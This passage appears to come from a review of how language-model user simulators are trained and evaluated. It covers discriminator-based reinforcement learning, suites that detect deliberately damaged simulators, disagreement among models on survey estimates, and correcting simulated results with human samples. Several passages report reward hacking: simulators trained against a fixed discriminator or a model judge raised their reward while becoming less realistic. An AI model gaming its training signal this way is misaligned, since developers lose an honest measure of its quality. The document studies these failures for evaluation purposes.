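| Simulator | Requirements conveyed | Looks human to a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
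| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many valid conversations as the best earlier simulator. Better fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, accounted for 13.7 of the 32.1 points it gained. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which has to produce many more conversations to get 100 valid ones.

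Gul and colleagues say that reinforcement learning did not reduce naturalness. That is true of the share of conversations that fooled at least one detector, but the detectors' average scores are less reassuring:

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to spot this one simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on many simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
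| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

Both detectors trained on simulated users recognised UserLM-2.0 more easily after reinforcement learning. The definition of "valid" hides this because it only requires fooling one of the three detectors. Retraining the discriminator stopped the crudest trick, but the simulator still developed habits that a newly trained detector could recognise.

### Sounding natural and staying on task

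With most of these methods, simulators that stay on task tend to sound artificial, and those that sound more human tend to leave things out. Real users stay on task and still sound human, so this trade-off comes from how the simulators work. A person already knows what they want, while a simulator works from a written description. A simulator that follows the description closely tends to repeat its wording, and one that writes more freely can leave out parts of it.

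Gul and colleagues tested how the two aims interact by removing parts of UserLM-2.0's reward:

| Reward | Requirements conveyed | Looks human to a detector | Ends the conversation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 71.8% | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| Without naturalness | 90.4% | 42.0% | 56.2% | 20.7% |
| Without coverage and termination | 89.8% | 81.2% | 30.3% | 19.0% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 88.7% | 11.3% | 73.4% | 7.8% |
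| With a model judge's rating for naturalness | 91.6% | 14.0% | 80.7% | 10.5% |

Using the fixed discriminator or the model judge to reward naturalness made conversations look much less human than using no naturalness reward. A developer who relied on either would have seen the reward rise while the simulator became less realistic.

Removing the coverage reward, on the other hand, hardly changed how much of the goal the simulator conveyed. The discriminator used in training is given the goal as well as the messages. Since real users nearly always convey their goals, an incomplete conversation looks simulated, so a good enough discriminator also pushes the simulator to stay on task. However, without the coverage reward the simulator became worse at ending conversations and ended only 30.3% of them.

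Complicated goals remain difficult for simulators. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time when the goal had one requirement, 50% with three and 13% with seven. Real users' conversations were valid 82% of the time with seven. A developer who generates one conversation per goal and discards the invalid ones will therefore end up with too many simple goals. In Gul and colleagues' test, 29% of the goals had one or two requirements, but these would produce about half of the valid conversations. Repeating each goal until it produces a valid conversation would restore the balance, but a goal with seven requirements would need about eight attempts on average.

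## Tests of the fidelity measures, and when simulated results can be used

A fidelity score can rise while a simulator gets worse, as it did when Gul and colleagues trained a simulator against a fixed discriminator. Before relying on a high score, a developer needs to know what affects the score.

Different measures of the same simulator can also contradict each other. Veyret and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge simulated customer messages on coherence, similarity to the real message and faithfulness to the assigned role. It rated its own messages highest on all three, but those messages were the easiest for their discriminator to detect, and human volunteers rated its whole conversations the least realistic. The judge also scored GPT-4o mini's messages as more coherent than those of real customers (4.87 against 4.30), so a simulator that matched real customers' coherence would get a lower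 score.

Other fidelity measures are little help in judging whether a simulator suits a particular purpose, such as training an assistant. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' text with real users' on nine properties. The fine-tuned simulator, which had produced the best assistant, was closest to real users on six, including message length and typing errors. No simulator was clearly closest on word length, capitalisation or the mix of parts of speech. The experiment included only four simulators, too few to establish which properties predict a good assistant.

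A score's name can also be misleading. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes a naturalness score. A model judge is given examples of people and of an ordinary simulator, then tries to pick the person from a new pair. The paper warns that the score measures distance from the ordinary simulator's habits rather than closeness to people. A simulator with unfamiliar faults could therefore score well.

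### Simulators damaged on purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested fidelity measures by damaging a simulator in ten known ways and checking whether its scores fell. GPT-5.6 Terra replayed a recorded session twice with the same new agent, working from a profile of the original user's goal, requirements and manner. One replay used the normal set-up, and the other had a single harmful change. Both replays had the same task and agent, so a hard task or a weak agent was unlikely to explain a consistent difference in their scores.

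The researchers applied this test to their own new suite and to four earlier ones: SimulatorArena, SWE-Together, a toolkit called VISTA, and the behaviour counts behind the User-Sim Index. A suite counted as detecting a kind of damage if the 95% interval for the average fall in at least one of its measures lay above zero. The new suite detected all ten kinds, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together six each, VISTA five, and the behaviour counts none.

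The following table gives, for eight kinds of damage, the share of pairs in which the undamaged replay scored higher on each suite's best measure. A measure that scored replays at random would get 50%.

| Change to the simulated user | New suite | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | 67% | 52% | 62% | 55% |
| Forgets the requirements | 60% | 50% | 53% | 53% |
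| Approves broken work | 63% | 53% | 41% | 51% |
| Stops too early | 56% | 51% | 42% | 71% |
| Writes in another style | 70% | 60% | 51% | 56% |
| Switches language | 75% | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| Helps to debug the work | 68% | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| States every requirement at the start | 53% | 58% | 57% | 57% |

Comparing sets of 100 sessions instead of single pairs makes a small but consistent difference easier to see. When users in the damaged set stated all their requirements at the start, the new suite scored the undamaged set higher in every comparison. But when users in the damaged set approved broken work, VISTA's measures scored that set higher in at least 99% of comparisons. Those users stayed polite and on task, and VISTA mainly checks whether a user is consistent with their profile, knowledge and goal.

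The count of zero for the User-Sim Index slightly understates how well it detects damage. Its behaviour counts form one number for a whole set of conversations, so it had only one chance to detect each kind of damage. When the writing style had changed, it scored the undamaged set higher in 91% of comparisons, but the criterion required more than 97.5%.

The remaining two kinds of damage distort comparisons between agents. In one, the profile recorded a person's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait, so the simulated user stayed dissatisfied even with good work. SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together all detected this. In the other, the simulated user favoured one agent, excusing its errors and praising it more warmly. None of the four earlier suites detected this favouritism, which is a serious fault in a benchmark because it can raise the favoured agent's ranking while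 each conversation looks normal.

The new suite looks for favouritism by comparing the ranking of agents from simulated users' reactions with a reference ranking. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau. If the rankings put $C$ pairs of agents in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for $n$ agents. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04 in the new suite, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. It lowered the equivalent measure in SimulatorArena by 0.03, with an interval that just reached zero. With nine agents, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.056, so both falls were smaller than one reversal and the verdicts of "detected" and "missed" were close.

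The new measure had a clearer advantage in a separate test. When all the favoured agent's sampled replays were biased, it separated biased from unbiased sets with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier measure. When only a tenth were biased, its AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance.

### What detecting all ten shows

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed their suite with these failures in mind, and some of its measures match a kind of damage almost exactly. For example, one checks whether the user keeps to the original requirements, and another checks the user's manner. The suite's success in detecting all ten kinds of damage therefore shows that it covers the failures its designers had thought of. To find out whether it would detect failures they had not thought of, other researchers would have to test it on new kinds of damage chosen after the suite was finalized.

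The counting rule also favours suites with many measures, and the new suite has eight main ones. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would penalise a harmless change 18% of the time ($1-0.975^8$). All ten changes in the experiment were harmful, so it doesn't show how often the suite would penalise a harmless one.

Making the simulator stop too early exposed a more basic weakness in the measures, which is that a simulator can score better with two faults that offset each other than with one. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real people, so cutting its sessions short made their length more realistic. Its score for matching people's mix of message types rose by 18 points, and only the suite's checks on individual sessions detected the damage.

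The suite is also poor at screening individual conversations. At a threshold that accepted 5% of damaged replays, its best measure accepted only 10% of undamaged ones. The suite is more useful for comparing whole simulators than for filtering simulated data.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give examples of failures they did not plant, but these can be hard to judge. One person wanted an idea for a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history. In a replay with a different agent and no planted failures, the simulated user chose internet mysteries, then asked for a matching logo and banner. The replay got full marks for keeping the goal on VISTA and SWE-Together, but was rated as major drift on the new suite. The person had asked for suggestions, though, and might well have chosen another topic if a different agent had offered it.

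### Why no simulator was best at everything

The suite scores a simulator at three levels. The ranking score measures how well simulated reactions reproduce the reference ranking of agents. The population score compares the habits of simulated and real users as groups, such as how often they report bugs. The session score checks whether each simulated user keeps one particular person's goal, requirements and manner. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied it to six simulators, using the same 351 sessions:

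| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Session | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

Terra's results show how a simulator can do well on sessions and badly on populations. One person wanted an aiming overlay for a video game and complained that its colour was not updating. Terra, playing the same person, named the programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it. It kept the person's goal but showed far too much expertise. Across all sessions, Terra's messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as people's did.

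To rank agents, a simulated user also has to apply the same standards to good and bad work. In one pair of replays, one agent produced a logo and banner as image files, while another only wrote prompts for making them. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A simulator can imitate a person's goals and manner well and still fail to show such differences between agents.

SimulatorArena's simulator had the best ranking score, a tau of 0.67, which means it agreed with the reference ranking on 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. The Sonnet 5 simulator agreed on 26. A difference of four pairs is weak evidence for choosing one over the other, especially if some agents were nearly equal. The reference ranking is also questionable. It comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, in which a model labelled people's reactions. An agent gains a point when a user accepts its work or ends the session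 and loses one when a user corrects or rejects its work, so a user who gives up and leaves raises the agent's score.

The session scores are not fully comparable either, because MIMESIS received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the profile-based simulators received a fuller description of the person. For a developer choosing an agent, the ranking score matters more than the overall score, on which the top two simulators differ by one point.

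### Disagreement when there are no human answers

All these measures need records of real people. A researcher with a new survey question has none, but can put the question to several models and see whether their answers agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether disagreement between simulators shows which estimates are wrong. Six models answered 60 questions from existing international surveys while playing randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries. The estimates were levels in each country and differences between pairs of countries.

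To decide whether an estimate was right, Zerhoudi set a margin of 0.10, or ten percentage points, before looking at the human answers. If $\hat\delta$ is the estimated error and SE its standard error, which combines the sampling error of the survey and the simulation, there are three verdicts:

- **Supported:** $|\hat\delta|+1.96\,\text{SE}\le0.10$.
- **Contradicted:** $|\hat\delta|-1.96\,\text{SE}>0.10$.
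- **Unresolved:** anything else.

Suppose a simulated estimate is off by 0.07. With a standard error of 0.01, the upper bound is $0.07+0.0196=0.0896$, which is below the margin, so the estimate is supported. With a standard error of 0.12, the upper bound is about 0.31 and the lower bound is below zero. The estimate is then unresolved, because the true error could be negligible or three times the margin. Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from widening it to suit a small survey, which would make a simulator easier to approve when they collect less evidence.

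Zerhoudi measured disagreement as the average distance of the six estimates from their mean. An invalid estimate had greater disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time for contrasts (an AUC of 0.87) and 71% of the time for levels.

Errors that the models share explain much of the difference. Suppose all six models put support for a policy at 70% in Kenya and 60% in France, when the true figures are 55% and 45%. Both estimates are 15 points too high, and comparing the models' answers would not reveal this because they all agree. The 10-point contrast between the countries is still correct, because the shared error cancels. In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variance in the errors was common to the six models, so disagreement among them could not reveal it. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country and so cancelled in contrasts between countries.

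Zerhoudi checked this explanation by estimating the shared error for each answer in seven countries and subtracting it from the simulated levels in the other five. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 points to 12.9, whereas corrections taken from unrelated questions increased it to 24.6. Human answers from some countries can therefore improve estimates for others, although the corrected average error was still above the ten-point margin.

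Disagreement was less useful in practice than its AUC of 0.87 suggests. Before any human checks, 63.7% of the contrasts with a clear verdict were invalid. After Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement, about half of those left had no clear verdict, and 54.8% of the others were still invalid. Researchers can use disagreement to decide which contrasts to check first, but low disagreement is a poor reason to skip checking.

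Some of the 0.87 may also come from easy cases. The analysis included every answer option, and models can easily agree, correctly, that hardly anyone picks some options. When Zerhoudi kept only the option the models chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts. For levels it was 0.35, so the models tended to agree more when they were wrong.

These results concern single survey answers. When a developer uses a simulator to test agents, the simulator's error may differ from one agent to another, so the developer can't assume that it cancels out when comparing them.

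### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who can afford some human answers can use them to correct the simulated ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review several methods, including prediction-powered inference. The researcher surveys a modest number of people, has the simulator predict those same people's answers, and then has it predict the answers of a much larger group from the same population. The corrected average is

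$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{sample}}-\bar f_{\text{large}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the people's average answer, $\bar f_{\text{sample}}$ is the simulator's average prediction for them, and $\bar f_{\text{large}}$ is its average for the larger group.

Suppose 60% of 200 people support a policy, while the simulator predicts 72% for them and 70% for 10,000 others. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected estimate is $60-(72-70)=58\%$. The simulator's 12-point overestimate cancels because it affects both predictions. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that these 200 people are slightly more favourable than the population. The method chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions contain no information, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate becomes the human average.

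The correction doesn't require an accurate simulator, but the people must come from the population of interest, and their answers must not have been in the simulator's training data. The correction also can't guarantee that the estimate from any one small sample will be close to the truth.

An inaccurate simulator saves little money, however, because the study still needs almost as many people. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of people needed to estimate an average falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that the model explains. A model that explains half the variation would cut a sample of 1,000 to about 500. The digital twins whose answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they simulate explain about 4% of the variation, so they would cut the sample to about 960.

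Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 people.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found a similar limit in two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, adding predictions from models fine-tuned on a pilot raised precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to a sample of 1,657. A simple regression on answers to four questions about vaccine attitudes came within three percentage points of the best model's gain in every treatment group. In Ghana, where the questionnaire did not cover these attitudes, the models brought no comparable benefit.

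The same experiment shows why researchers should not use uncorrected predictions to estimate an effect. Among the Swedish participants whom Batistoni and colleagues had held back for testing, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After fine-tuning on the pilot, their estimates ranged from 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's own estimate of 1.6. The models had learned the pilot's result, including its sampling error. Across all the Swedish treatments, predicting no effect was about as accurate as using the models' estimates.

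### What past success can't certify

Many researchers show that a simulator matches people in some past studies, then use it without correction in a new one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't support a firm conclusion about people, even if the match was close. The past studies may have been in the simulator's training data, and small errors can distort an effect if they differ between the groups the researcher compares.

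For example, a simulator might overstate support by 5 points among Democrats and understate it by 5 among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, the errors would average to zero, but the estimated gap between the parties would be off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

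They see less risk in using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, but the savings from this are also uncertain. In a comparison with 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would not help a researcher tell whether people would show the effect.

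Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, reach a similar conclusion for companies that compare two versions of a product. They give conditions for using human results from earlier tests to correct a simulated one. Given the simulated response and the user's traits, knowing which version the user saw must not help predict the human response. The relation between simulated and human responses must also be the same in the new test as in the earlier ones.

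Past data can disprove the first condition for old changes to a product, but can't confirm it for a new one. If a shop has only ever tested the wording of its buttons, it can't tell from those tests whether a simulator will be wrong about its first subscription offer. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, point out that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new ideas, where simulation would be most valuable.

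They tried the method on headlines from the website Upworthy. In 417 tests, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions gave an effect 39% as large. Correcting the predictions with human results from other headline tests, using the two more flexible methods, raised this to between 62% and 68%. The corrected estimates were still about a third too small, though Persson and colleagues describe the gap as closed because the remaining difference could be due to chance. This was also a favourable case, because human results from thousands of similar tests were available for the correction.

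A simulator that has matched people in ten similar tests still deserves more trust than one that has failed those tests. Experiments with people also require assumptions, for example when a company applies last year's result to this year's customers. But they at least measure how the new offer affects real people, which a simulation can't do.

### Deciding which results need people

These findings suggest a procedure. For example, a shop may want to replace its returns agent and have already run both the old agent and the new one with simulated customers.

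1. **Write down the decision, the quantity and the margin before running anything.** The shop might need the difference between the agents' success rates to within ten points. If it also has to plan staffing, it needs the levels, which are harder to get right.

2. **Compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking people.** Zerhoudi's rule is to use people when the probability that the estimate is invalid exceeds the cost of the human check divided by the cost of the mistake. If a check costs $900 and a bad choice of agent would cost $10,000, the threshold is 9%. Even the survey contrasts on which simulators agreed were wrong far more often than that. If the simulation only decides which of 20 draft prompts to test next, a mistake may cost less than the check, and the shop can go ahead without people.

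3. **Look for human results on the same quantity, with similar users and agents, and apply the margin rule.** A contradicted simulator should not be used for this decision. An unresolved one needs more data, and how lifelike its messages are is no substitute.

4. **Where there are no such results, run simulators from several model families and send the estimates with the most disagreement to people first.** Agreement doesn't exempt the rest. A new kind of product, or customers whom models are known to represent badly, as Pew found for Republicans and Black adults, should move an estimate up the list.

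5. **Make the human sample large enough to settle the question.** With success rates near 50%, confirming a simulated difference to within ten points takes at least 192 human conversations per agent, even if the simulator turns out to be exactly right. That many conversations would also measure the difference to within ten points without a simulator. Persson and colleagues recommend larger human pilots when more customers are affected, a mistake costs more per customer or the change is less like earlier ones.

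6. **Correct the simulated estimate with the human sample, and compare its precision with that of the human data alone and of a simple regression.** If the simulator adds little, the shop can report the human result and leave the simulated customers out.

7. **Repeat the human check when the agent, the simulator or the customers change substantially.** If the new agent starts asking for missing details where the old one guessed, the earlier comparison no longer shows how simulated customers' errors affect the score.
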